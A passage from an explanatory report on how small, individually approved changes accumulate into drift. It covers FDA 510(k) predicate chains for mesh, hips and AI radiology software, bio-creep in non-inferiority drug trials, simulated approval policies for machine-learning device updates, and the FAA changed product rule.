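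This family shows how the conditions of use can drift while the product stays much the same. Mersilene had been used as a hernia mesh since the 1950s. ProteGen's maker cited it as a predicate, although *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. ProteGen then became the predicate for other pelvic meshes. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* reports that the maker withdrew ProteGen as complications increased, but that the later meshes that depended on its clearance stayed on sale.

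Direct evidence came slowly even after the FDA demanded it. In 2012 the agency issued 119 orders for safety studies of vaginal mesh. Heneghan and colleagues found that in 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. The FDA moved mesh for prolapse into its high-risk class in 2016, and in April 2019, as a BMJ blog post recounts, it ordered manufacturers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair.

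### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-known single lineage is that of the DePuy ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its predicates and found 95 different devices. They also noted that a maker can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. A hip can therefore combine a well-tested stem from one ancestor with a well-tested cup from another, even if no surgeon has ever implanted the two together.

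Ardaugh and colleagues noted that nobody had ever assessed the safety and effectiveness of many predicates, and that some had gone out of use because of poor clinical results. They concluded that the FDA had cleared a device "that was never shown to be safe and effective" (quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals). The ASR's high rate of revision (further surgery to repair or replace an implant) became evident after nine months in the Australian joint registry, which compared the hip with all other conventional total hips. Ardaugh and colleagues thought that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the ASR went on sale.

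A direct comparison of the device with its competitors found a serious fault within a year, and none of the earlier comparisons had required anyone to make one. This makes the case stronger than the number 95 alone would, because a long ancestry does not make a hip fail, and many sound implants probably have one.

### AI programs that changed their task

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) reviewed the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices came, in the first generation, from devices that did not use AI. In radiology, the devices' task often changed along the chain of predicates. The authors considered this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

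In *Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the chains of predicates behind 98 programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. One chain begins with OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. The FDA had admitted it by the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate, so its evidence had to be about the program itself. The maker of Transpara, a breast-cancer program, then claimed equivalence to OsteoDetect. Transpara became the usual predicate for later breast-cancer programs and an ancestor of one for prostate cancer. In another chain, the predicate for a program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound is one that detects breast lesions on ultrasound.

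In the first of these lines, a reviewer would be wrong to mark OsteoDetect as the last assessed version and count the links from there, because its assessment was about fractures and is almost worthless as evidence about tumours. Any good evidence for Transpara must come from tests on breast images, so the reviewer should look for those tests and mark Transpara by what they covered. Outsiders often cannot do this. Of the 98 programs, the public summaries for 56 did not explain how the developers decided the correct answer for each test image, and Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13.

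How much change a tracer finds also depends on how broadly they define the task. Youssef and colleagues reported no mismatch in function among the 67 programs that prioritise urgent scans. But *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (Shrestha, 2026) lists one such program, for head scans, that was the predicate for others that look for rib fractures and for free gas in the abdomen. These programs all do the same task if it is defined as putting urgent scans first, but they do three different tasks if it is defined as recognising a particular condition.

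Shrestha writes for Innolitics, a company that sells help with FDA clearance, so his figures are best checked against the FDA's records. He screened 1,457 records of AI devices and counted 85 whose predicate was for a different region of the body. He reports that the FDA repeatedly asked these companies to show how accurate their programs were in the new region, but did not ask for data on patient outcomes. If he is right, many of these links have some direct evidence of accuracy but none of benefit to patients.

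When a device is too far from any predicate, he advises companies either to take the De Novo route or to split the distance into two clearances. His example is an ultrasound company that went from the bladder to the prostate and then to a nerve in the arm, so that "each hop read as a modest delta". Good tests may have supported each step, but a reviewer who sees a series of small steps should consider that someone may have chosen their size to suit the rule.

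### Where the trail goes cold

Tracing one link is easy, but tracing further back is much harder. *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices* (Robles, 2021) used a computer program to extract predicates from tens of thousands of FDA documents. It then traced back from the 532 orthopaedic devices that the FDA cleared in 2020 and found that few had a complete record for even four links.

| Links back | New devices with every predicate identified |
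|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 9% |

The number of predicates also grows quickly with each generation traced back. The 532 devices cited more than 1,800 predicates, which cited more than 6,100, which cited more than 17,000. Because many devices share ancestors, those 17,000 citations referred to only about 3,400 distinct products, fewer than 3% of which had gone through premarket approval.

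Records of old clearances are often missing, and some documents identify a predicate only by a brand name that covers several models. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA could not trace the decisions behind its current clearances because its data systems were inadequate. The graph also leaves out changes that a maker judged too minor for a new submission, so the device on sale may differ from the one the FDA cleared.

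A reviewer who finds a gap should record it and not assume that the missing link was sound. If the records run out after three links, the last assessed version on that path is unknown, and the reviewer can say only that the chain has at least three links. Whoever keeps a current product's records can prevent such gaps with little effort by noting, at each approval, the reference version, the evidence for the difference and the last assessed version.

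### Recalled ancestors

A device based on a predicate's design may also have its faults. Zargar and Carr found three meshes that makers had recalled because flaws in design or material seriously harmed patients. By the time of its recall, each had been on the market for three to five years and had become an ancestor of other meshes. Of the 74 new meshes with usable records, 12 descended from at least one of the three, and the recalled ancestor was on average three generations back.

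Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied this across all kinds of device. They took 156 cases from 2017 to 2021 in which a device cleared through the 510(k) route had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. In 44.1% of the cases the device had a predicate with its own Class I recall, and 48.1% of the recalled devices later served as predicates. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers also found that devices with recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices whose predicates had no recalls.

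An inherited flaw is only one possible explanation for this large difference. Some types of device are more dangerous than others, and a new device is usually the same type as its predicate, so recalls would cluster in families even if no design fault were passed on. A company may also cite a recalled device because it has fixed the fault. *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?* (Shapiro, 2019) describes a plate for hip fractures whose screw heads broke off. The maker recalled it, redesigned the screw and cited the recalled plate as a predicate for the repaired one, with tests showing that the new screw did not break in the same way. When a new version has a recalled ancestor, a reviewer can therefore check whether it still has the part that failed.

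A second study in the same issue, Everhart and colleagues' *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), examined which features of a predicate are associated with later recalls. According to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), recalls were more likely among devices that cited several predicates. An earlier internal FDA analysis found more reports of harm for devices that cited more than five. New combinations of old parts may cause some of these problems. But complicated devices also need more predicates and have more parts that can fail, and a study of associations cannot easily separate the two explanations. Everhart's team wanted more guidance for such submissions but did not want to abolish the route, which one of them credited with encouraging innovation and competition.

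The FDA had been particularly worried about "split predicates", where a company cites one device for its intended use and a different one for its technology. After an internal review in 2010, it proposed to restrict or end the practice, and manufacturers objected that this would hold back innovation. In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would drop the term and issue guidance on when a company may cite several predicates. According to Shapiro's 2019 account, a company may do so but must establish every element of equivalence with each one. Yet in his hip plate example, the company also cited a 1982 screw system solely to support the new screw, so the rule seems to allow some flexibility.

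### Does each clearance count as an assessment?

The Institute of Medicine's committee said that a 510(k) clearance shows only that a new device is equivalent to an earlier one, whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed. According to Shapiro, the committee's report concluded that the 510(k) process cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and that the government should scrap it.

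Shapiro thinks this misdescribes what the FDA does. He argues that the law allows the agency to clear a device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, the same standard that applies to premarket approval. Reviewers use the comparison to focus on the difference between the new device and the old one, and the company has to support that difference with tests, in a file that can run to thousands of pages. When earlier devices of a type have caused harm, reviewers commonly ask the maker of the next one for data on that problem. Shapiro compares the system to common law, in which judges build on settled cases instead of arguing every question afresh.

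Much of this is persuasive. Someone who looks only at the graph will overstate the danger, because the graph doesn't show which links are backed by thorough tests and which only by a written description. If every company tested its new device against current standards for everything that matters, each clearance would amount to a full assessment, and the number of earlier predicates would be irrelevant.

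However, the argument depends on Shapiro's passing claim that for most devices one can consider the elements of safety, such as electrical safety, sterility and mechanical strength, separately. This leaves out harm that comes from two elements in combination, or from a property nobody listed. It also assumes that the tests can detect the harm. At the time, according to the FDA's figures, its main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than one in ten submissions. The complications of pelvic mesh developed inside patients, often over years, and a test of burst strength could not have predicted them.

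The FDA also can't easily correct an early mistake. Shapiro considers it a strength that the agency must treat past clearances as binding, because companies can then predict its decisions. He mentions that the FDA has rescinded about 100 clearances in the history of the route, and that it can move a whole type of device into the high-risk class, as it did with mesh for prolapse. By the time it did so, the pelvic meshes had been in use for nearly twenty years.

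Premarket approval is no guarantee either. Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, told her university, UCSF (2013), that it does not always involve randomised trials. According to RAPS, Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023 and found that most features of the devices and of their pre-approval studies had no significant association with later recalls. A reviewer who marks a version as "fully assessed" should therefore also note what the assessment involved.

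### The FDA's proposals on predicates

In 2018 the FDA said it wanted companies to use newer predicates, because old ones might not reflect newer performance standards or what the agency had since learned about the risks of a type of device. About 20% of recent clearances had relied on a predicate more than ten years old. The FDA proposed to publish information about the devices cleared this way, but it did not claim that they were unsafe.

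Shapiro replied that an old predicate can be the better choice. A bone screw designed in 1982 would probably still be fine, and a material that has been in patients for decades has a record that a new one lacks. He also doubted that old predicates were common enough to need a policy. He pooled two samples covering 400 clearances and found that the median predicate was four years and four months old.

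That figure is less reassuring about drift. If companies usually compare a new device with one about four years old, a lineage gains a link about every four years, and pushing companies to use newer predicates would add links faster.

The FDA returned to the subject in 2023 with draft guidance on how to choose a predicate. FDA guidance does not bind companies or the agency, so it can influence the choice of predicate but cannot rule one out. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor who commented on Kadakia's findings, said Congress would have to change the law to bar companies from citing recalled devices.

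## Choosing which earlier version to compare with

When the FDA encourages companies to cite newer predicates, it is choosing which earlier version a new device should resemble. Anyone who justifies each version by its similarity to an earlier one has to make the same choice. A reviewer can compare a new version with the previous one, the original, or every version accepted so far. Most people choose the previous version, which lets small losses add up. Drug researchers have examined this problem closely because they often cannot compare a new drug with no treatment, which would be the most informative comparison.

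### Bio-creep in drug trials

Once a drug is known to prevent deaths or serious illness, doctors generally consider it unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo instead. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the existing one. If the new drug has fewer side effects or is easier to take, they may accept a slightly smaller benefit. The largest reduction they will accept, which they set in advance, is called the non-inferiority margin, and a trial that uses one is a non-inferiority trial. Bio-creep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last.

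In *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, Fleming (2008) considers an antibiotic that cures 80% of patients with pneumonia. If researchers set a margin of 15 percentage points and enrol 300 patients, a new antibiotic can pass even when its cure rate in the trial is 5.9 points lower. A drug whose true cure rate is 10 points lower will pass 18% of the time, although it leaves 50% more patients uncured. A 10-point margin would stop nearly all such drugs, but the trial would then need 672 patients if the two drugs were equally good, which gives companies a reason to prefer the wider margin.

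Fleming's example of a chain is a series of drugs for possible fungal infections in patients with a fever and too few white blood cells. The first drug won approval in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit. A second drug matched it, with a success rate of 49% for each. A third then had a lower success rate than the second, 23.7% against 30.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.1 to 12 points worse. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee concluded that this result was not adequate evidence. The third drug would have passed with a margin of 15 points, and a company could then have compared a fourth drug with it.

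The second drug's success rate also fell from 49% to 30.1% between the two trials, partly because the researchers had changed the definition of a persistent fever. A non-inferiority trial relies on what statisticians call the constancy assumption, which is that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the trials that established its benefit. If bacteria have become resistant to the old antibiotic, a new antibiotic that does nothing for these patients will match it and pass the trial.

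Careless trials have a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which is what the company hopes to find in this kind of trial. A poor test of a new software version can help it pass in the same way, for example if most test cases are so easy that both versions get them right.

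### How often bio-creep appeared in simulations

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, noted that people had discussed bio-creep mainly as a theoretical possibility, and used simulations to find out when it occurs. Each simulated series had eleven trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten each compared a new drug with one that had already passed. A new drug passed if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the older drug's benefit over placebo. The researchers simulated 1,000 series for each combination of settings and counted those in which a harmful or ineffective drug passed. They called a drug ineffective if patients on placebo died or fell ill at most 10% faster than patients who took it.

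The table gives the worst result in each group of settings. All of these came from the smallest trials, which stopped after 100 deaths or other events.

| Setting | Series in which an ineffective drug passed | Series in which a harmful drug passed |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| Drugs' effects vary at random from trial to trial | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
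| Drugs' effects shrink steadily from trial to trial | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| Effects shrink, and each new drug tends to resemble the current one or be somewhat worse | up to 23.3% | up to 18.8% |

Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that bio-creep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails. In many of the settings where the assumption held, no ineffective drug passed. They also tried two ways of choosing the older drug to compare with, taking either the one with the best results or the one that would make it easiest for an ineffective drug to pass. The choice made little difference when the constancy assumption held.

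These results are reassuring for drugs, but they apply only partly to a chain of versions. Each simulated test still compared the new drug indirectly with placebo, by combining the new trial with the estimated benefit of the older drug over placebo and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate. When the researchers ignored this uncertainty, harmful drugs passed in as many as 36% of series. The hospital's rule for its screening program included no comparison with a fixed reference, because it used only the latest difference.

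The first three rows are also based on the assumption that new drugs come from the same pool, however good or bad the current drug is. Developers of software and machines usually build each version from the last, so a fault in one tends to pass to the next. The last row is closer to this. In one of its settings, the share of series with an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23.3% when the only change was that new drugs tended to be a little worse than the current drug instead of a little worse than the first. The researchers tested this change only together with shrinking effects, so they did not measure how much damage it would do alone.

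The first trial mattered too. In one setting examined closely, the series that later let through an ineffective drug had started with an estimate of the first drug's benefit that was about a fifth larger on the scale used in the analysis. An inflated first result makes every later drug look better against placebo than it is. An assessor should therefore check the original assessment with particular care, since its errors carry over into the later comparisons.

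Several medical researchers have since warned about particular chains. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation, some with margins that allow over one and a half times the expected rate of bad outcomes. For drugs that prevent migraine, *A victim of its own progress* recommends that researchers base the margin at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. This keeps a fixed reference point in the argument even when the comparison is with a recent drug.

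### Feng, Emerson and Simon's test of an acceptable update

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied these ideas to medical programs that learn from data. At the time, the FDA approved only "locked" programs, which do not change after approval, and reviewed later updates separately. It had just proposed that companies could agree on a procedure in advance and then release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify the procedure, so Feng and colleagues designed several and simulated which updates each would approve.

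They considered programs that say whether a patient has a disease, and scored each on two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program correctly clears. An update is acceptable compared with an earlier version if

- neither measure is lower by more than the margin, and
- at least one measure is higher.

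The second condition makes this stricter than the hospital's rule, because a version that is slightly worse in every way fails. It still isn't enough to stop a chain from declining. Take a margin of 0.05 and these three versions:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| B | 0.76 | 0.82 | Acceptable: sensitivity falls by 0.04, specificity rises |
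| C | 0.78 | 0.78 | Acceptable: specificity falls by 0.04, sensitivity rises |

Version C is worse than version A on both measures, although each update improved one of them. A developer could honestly call each update a trade-off, but only a direct comparison between A and C shows that the two together brought patients no benefit.

### The approval policies

In the simulations, the developer proposes a new version at regular intervals, and data from patients accumulate in the meantime. A policy decides which proposals to approve, and the latest approved version goes into use. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

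- **Approve everything.**
- **Never update.** The original stays in use.
- **Compare with the last approved version.** The developer must show, in a statistical test at the 5% level, that the new version is acceptable compared with the one in use.
- **Compare with the original.** The test is the same, but the reference is always the first version.
- **Compare with all approved versions.** The new version must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and the policy limits the expected number of mistakes.
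- **Compare with all approved versions, with rewards.** This adds a larger allowance for mistakes when the developer proves real improvements.

If test results were exact, comparing each new version with all approved versions would limit the total loss in sensitivity or specificity to one margin, because the new version would have to score within 0.05 of the best approved version on each measure. With a chain of *n* comparisons, each with the previous version only, the loss can reach *n* margins. Keeping the old versions and running them on the same data as the new one is safer than comparing the new version with the best recorded score on each measure, because the highest of many measured scores is probably partly luck.

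Test results are not exact, so a policy that makes many decisions will eventually make mistakes. Feng and colleagues call it a bad approval when the policy approves a version that is actually unacceptable compared with *any* earlier approved version. Version C would be a bad approval because it is unacceptable compared with A, even though it is acceptable compared with B. This definition therefore counts bio-creep as a mistake. If errors were counted only against the last approved version, a policy could have a perfect record while the program got worse. Their main measure of error, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent time window.

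### How the policy spends and regains its error allowance

The policy that compares with all approved versions starts with an allowance of 0.2 expected bad approvals within a window of 15 time points. Each time the developer proposes a version, the policy spends part of the allowance on testing it. If it spends 0.02, the chance that it will wrongly approve that version is at most 2%. The chance of each mistake is limited, and the expected number of mistakes is at most the sum of these chances, so the policy keeps within its limit by ensuring that

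sum of the amounts spent on tests in the window ≤ 0.2.

When a test drops out of the window, its share of the allowance becomes available again. If the policy divides the allowance equally among 15 proposals, each gets about 0.013, so the developer needs considerably stronger evidence than in a test at the 5% level. A developer who makes fewer proposals can have more of the allowance for each, so frequent small updates require stronger evidence per update. If a policy instead tests every update at 5%, the expected number of mistakes grows with the number of updates.

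The length of the window is a compromise. If it were infinite, the policy would never regain any of its allowance, and after enough proposals it could hardly approve even a good update. A very short window would restore the allowance almost at once, so the policy could make many mistakes over the years. The limit applies only within each window, so even with a window of 15, an allowance of 0.2 per window would permit nearly three expected bad approvals over 200 time points.

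The policy needs only one share of the allowance for all the earlier versions in the comparison, because it tests the new version against them in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the new version is truly unacceptable compared with the third and seventh versions. It can be approved only if it wrongly passes the test against the third, and the chance of that is at most the share used. Adding earlier versions to the list therefore doesn't raise the chance of a bad approval.

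The policy also lets a proposal wait for more patient data, up to a preset limit, and divides the amount spent among the repeated looks at the data. A slightly better version that fails an early look may still pass a later one.

In the version with rewards, the developer can earn extra allowance by proving that an update is better than the last "benchmark", which is an approved version that itself beat the benchmark before it. The policy then limits bad approvals in proportion to the number of new benchmarks. Feng and colleagues did not count ordinary approvals because a developer could then alternate between two versions, one with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.76 and the other with the figures reversed. Each is an acceptable update to the other, so the developer could collect approvals indefinitely without improving anything. Benchmarks prevent this because a version that is better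 than the last benchmark is also better than all the earlier ones, whereas a version that is acceptable compared with the last one may not be acceptable compared with those before it.

### What happened when versions got worse, and when they rose and fell

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer whose proposals slowly deteriorate. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a company simplifies a program so that it needs fewer measurements from each patient. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other. The developer alternated which measure got worse, so both were 0.0125 lower after every two steps. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, each for 200 time points with a margin of 0.05.

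In a second simulation of 100 time points, the proposals improved for the first fifteen, then alternated between ten time points of getting worse and ten of getting better. Feng and colleagues considered this more realistic, since few companies would submit only bad updates. The table gives averages over the 50 runs of each simulation, with one figure for both sensitivity and specificity because the two were nearly equal in every case.

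| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final score | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Compare with last approved version | 9 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Compare with original | 1 | 0.78 | 42 | 0.75 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 1 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.80 |

The policy with rewards ended with almost the same scores as the policy without them. Feng and colleagues left "approve everything" out of the first simulation's results because it always ended with a program no better than guessing. In the second simulation, "approve everything" scored 0.71.

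In the steady decline case, comparing each new version with the last approved one let each measure fall by about 0.07 over nine approvals. That is more than the margin, so the final version would have failed a direct comparison with the original. Comparing each new version with the original, or with all approved versions, stopped the decline almost immediately, with a loss of about 0.01, which the margin allows.

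When versions rose and fell in quality, comparison with the original did worst of the three policies. The original scored only 0.70, and early updates raised the score well above that, but the policy kept testing each proposal against 0.70. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 passed easily because 0.75 is still clearly better than the original's score. The policy approved 42 updates, including bad ones, and its results rose and fell almost as if it had approved everything. Comparison with the original can stop a product from becoming worse than it was at the start, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

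Comparison with the last approved version did well here, probably because proposals in a falling phase were worse than the version in use on both measures and so failed the requirement to improve on at least one. This policy fails when one update loses more on one measure than it gains on the other, and the next update does the same with the measures swapped. A reviewer who knows only that each version in a chain was compared with the last approved one cannot tell which of these patterns the chain followed.

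Comparison with all approved versions was the only one of the three to do well in both simulations. Comparing with the original stopped the steady decline, and comparing with the improved versions protected the gains. If an assessor can make only two comparisons, the original and the best later version are a sensible pair. The last assessed version should be one of the two in any case, since it is the only one supported by direct evidence.

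### What the stricter comparison costs

Good updates reach patients more slowly when they have to pass more tests. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the program on growing amounts of data, so the proposals generally improved. Every policy except never updating finished with scores of about 0.95, because a developer whose small improvement fails the test will eventually offer a large one that passes. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.83 when each update was compared with all approved versions, against 0.92 when every update was approved, which is a real loss for patients treated in the meantime. An assessor who expects rapid and mostly beneficial updates has some reason to choose a more lenient policy or to collect more data for each test.

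These results come from simulated data, and most of them assume that the patients and the way of collecting data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also tested cases in which the scores changed over time. The policies kept their error rates under control when the ranking of the versions stayed much the same, but did badly when it changed. In the simulation where the ranking changed, comparison with all approved versions gave an average score of 0.69, compared with 0.71 if the developer never updated, because versions that were worse overall looked better at certain moments. They recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using their policies. Their two policies that limit errors cannot do so indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. For anyone who wants both, Feng and colleagues suggest that a fully automatic approach may not be the answer, and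 that human experts could, for example, carry out a thorough analysis every couple of years.

The supply of test data is a further difficulty. The 2019 policies used newly collected patient data for each test. If a developer uses the same test set repeatedly, it can gradually fit its program to that set, and later scores will be too high. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022, with co-authors from the FDA) presents corrections for this problem. Existing corrections make the test stricter as the developer considers more modifications. The new methods also account for how similar the modifications are to one another. In the paper's trials, they approved substantially more beneficial updates while still controlling the rate of bad ones.

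### Why drift is easier to see from a distance

Even a reviewer with no interest in approval policies has a practical reason to compare with an early version. A small difference takes a very large test to detect, and the difference from a distant version may be large. Take the hospital's screening program again, whose detection rate falls from 95% to 85% over ten updates. Suppose the hospital tests each version on a separate group of patients who have the disease. It wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of patients needed for each version is approximately

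6.18 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the true detection rates of the two versions. The figure 6.18 follows from the chosen 80% and 5%. The part in square brackets measures how much the results will vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference. For a fall from 95% to 94%, this gives 6.18 × 0.1039 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,400.

| Comparison | Detection rates | Patients with the disease needed per version |
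|---|---|---|
| Update 1 with original | 95% and 94% | about 6,400 |
| Update 2 with original | 95% and 93% | about 1,700 |
| Update 5 with original | 95% and 90% | about 340 |
| Update 10 with original | 95% and 85% | about 110 |

If 1% of the people screened have the disease, the hospital would need to screen about 640,000 people per version to detect the first one-point fall, and about 11,000 to detect the ten-point fall.

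Suppose the hospital uses 110 patients in every comparison. It has less than a 10% chance of noticing any particular one-point fall between neighbouring versions, but about an 80% chance of noticing the total ten-point fall if it compares the tenth update with the original. The hospital should therefore expect a series of tests that each find "no significant difference" from the previous version, whether the program is unchanged or steadily declining.

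The hospital can improve the test by running both versions on the same scans. The versions agree on most scans, and only the disagreements help measure the difference between them. If an update misses 2% of the cases that the old version found and finds 1% that the old version missed, the hospital needs about 1,850 patients to detect the one-point fall, instead of 6,400 per version. This is one advantage of software over drugs, since doctors cannot treat the same case of pneumonia twice. But it works only if the developer has kept a working copy of the old version and old scans still resemble the ones the program now receives.

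Comparing with a much earlier version doesn't make a small tolerance any easier to prove. With the same error rates and separate groups, the hospital would still need about 5,900 patients per version to show that an unchanged program is no more than one point below the original. It would need about 235 per version to show that the program is no more than five points below. A small hospital may therefore be able to check a five-point limit on the total decline but not a one-point tolerance.

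### US rules for changes to a company's own device

The regulations require a company that changes its own cleared medical device to get a new 510(k) clearance only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The company makes this judgment first, so it could easily divide a large change into small ones and find each insignificant.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises a company, each time it changes a device, to compare the modified device with the one described in its most recent clearance, not with the version just before the change. If the cumulative effect of the changes since that clearance reaches the threshold for a new 510(k), the company should submit one. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

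Suppose a company changes the motor of an infusion pump, then the tubing, then the battery, and each change lowers the flow rate by 1%. The third pump differs from its predecessor by 1% but from the cleared pump by 3%, and the company should use the 3% figure to decide whether it needs a new clearance. Between clearances, comparing each new version with a fixed reference version prevents the error that the hospital made.

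Once the FDA clears the pump with the three changes, however, that pump becomes the new reference, and the company measures the next 3% from it. The company's list of changes restarts at zero, whether or not the clearance included thorough tests of the device itself. In the terms of the simulations, the FDA's reference version stays fixed between clearances and moves forward with each one.

*The Special 510(k) Program* (FDA, 2019) describes a quicker route that makes this easier to overlook. A company can use its own marketed device as the predicate when well-established methods exist to test the change. The FDA aims to decide within 30 days instead of 90, and it reviews summaries of the test results instead of complete reports. The company should include a table that compares the modified device with the cleared one, and should describe earlier changes that did not need a submission if the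 original submission would have covered changes of that kind. This tells the FDA about unreviewed changes, but only those made since the last clearance, so a reviewer who wants to know the total change after five Special 510(k)s will have to add up five tables.

Both documents are non-binding guidance, and the 2017 one excludes software changes, which the FDA covers separately. A company can still apply the same principle to software, and has more reason to, because it can release a software update in a day.

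### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA has developed the idea that Feng and colleagues were testing into predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a company describes future updates when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application for each. The National Law Review dates the first version of the guidance to December 2024 and the current one, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), to 18 August 2025. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has also finalised a document on how other agencies may adopt such plans.

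Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that, under the 2024 version of the guidance, a plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the current guidance covers when a modification still requires a new submission. By limiting the kinds of change in advance, a plan can rule out some forms of drift. For example, a plan to retrain a program on more images of the same kind does not permit the company to use the program for a different disease.

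A program can lose accuracy one update at a time even if every update is a permitted kind of change. An assessor should therefore check which version the plan's test method uses as the comparison for each update. A limit of "no more than one point below the current version" would allow the whole decline in the hospital example, with the regulator's agreement given in advance. A limit of "no more than one point below the version that the FDA authorised" would stop the decline at the second update. The assessor should also check whether the impact assessment considers the planned changes separately or together. If the company expects the program to improve, the plan should say whether later versions must keep those improvements, because a comparison with the authorised version alone would allow them to be lost.

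## Adding up small changes and looking for properties nobody compared

An assessor who compares the current version with a fixed earlier one can still miss drift. If the assessor judges each change alone, ten changes can each fall below the threshold for review, and nobody reviews them together. If the assessor compares only the properties people already measure, differences in other properties can keep growing. US aviation has had a rule against accumulated changes since 2000, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much it left uncovered.

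### The changed product rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It revises its safety standards over time, so a new design has to meet requirements that did not exist when older aircraft were certified. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, the changed product rule (14 CFR § 21.101) determines which edition of the standards applies.

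According to FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency adopted the current approach because manufacturers were designing fewer completely new aircraft and making more changes to approved ones. A later notice, FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), says more directly that incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

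By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. According to eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the official online text of the rule, a manufacturer may use an earlier edition in three cases:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question;
- meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

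A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. When deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA must also consider it "in context with all previous relevant design changes". If a manufacturer raises an aircraft's weight three times, the FAA should therefore consider the third increase together with the first two.

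A separate rule, section 21.19, covers the most extensive changes, which the FAA calls "substantial". The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) describes how the two rules relate to each other.

| Type of change | Which standards apply |
|---|---|
| Not significant | The manufacturer may use earlier standards, but generally none older than those in the existing certificate |
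| Significant | The latest standards apply to the change and the areas it affects, unless another exception covers them |
| Substantial | The aircraft needs a new type certificate, and the whole of it must meet the latest standards |

A change is substantial if it requires a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft meets the standards. The FAA explains in its guidance on the rule, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), that this means the old methods of showing compliance "could not be used in a similarity argument" for the changed aircraft (quoted in the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report*, 2026). So the FAA requires a full assessment once most of the old evidence no longer applies.

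Below that level, the FAA considers earlier changes when it chooses which edition of the standards applies, but the manufacturer has to show compliance only for the new change and the areas it affects. The FAA described this as the purpose of the rule, in contrast to re-evaluating the entire changed product. A change can therefore count as significant because of earlier changes without anyone having to test how they all work together.

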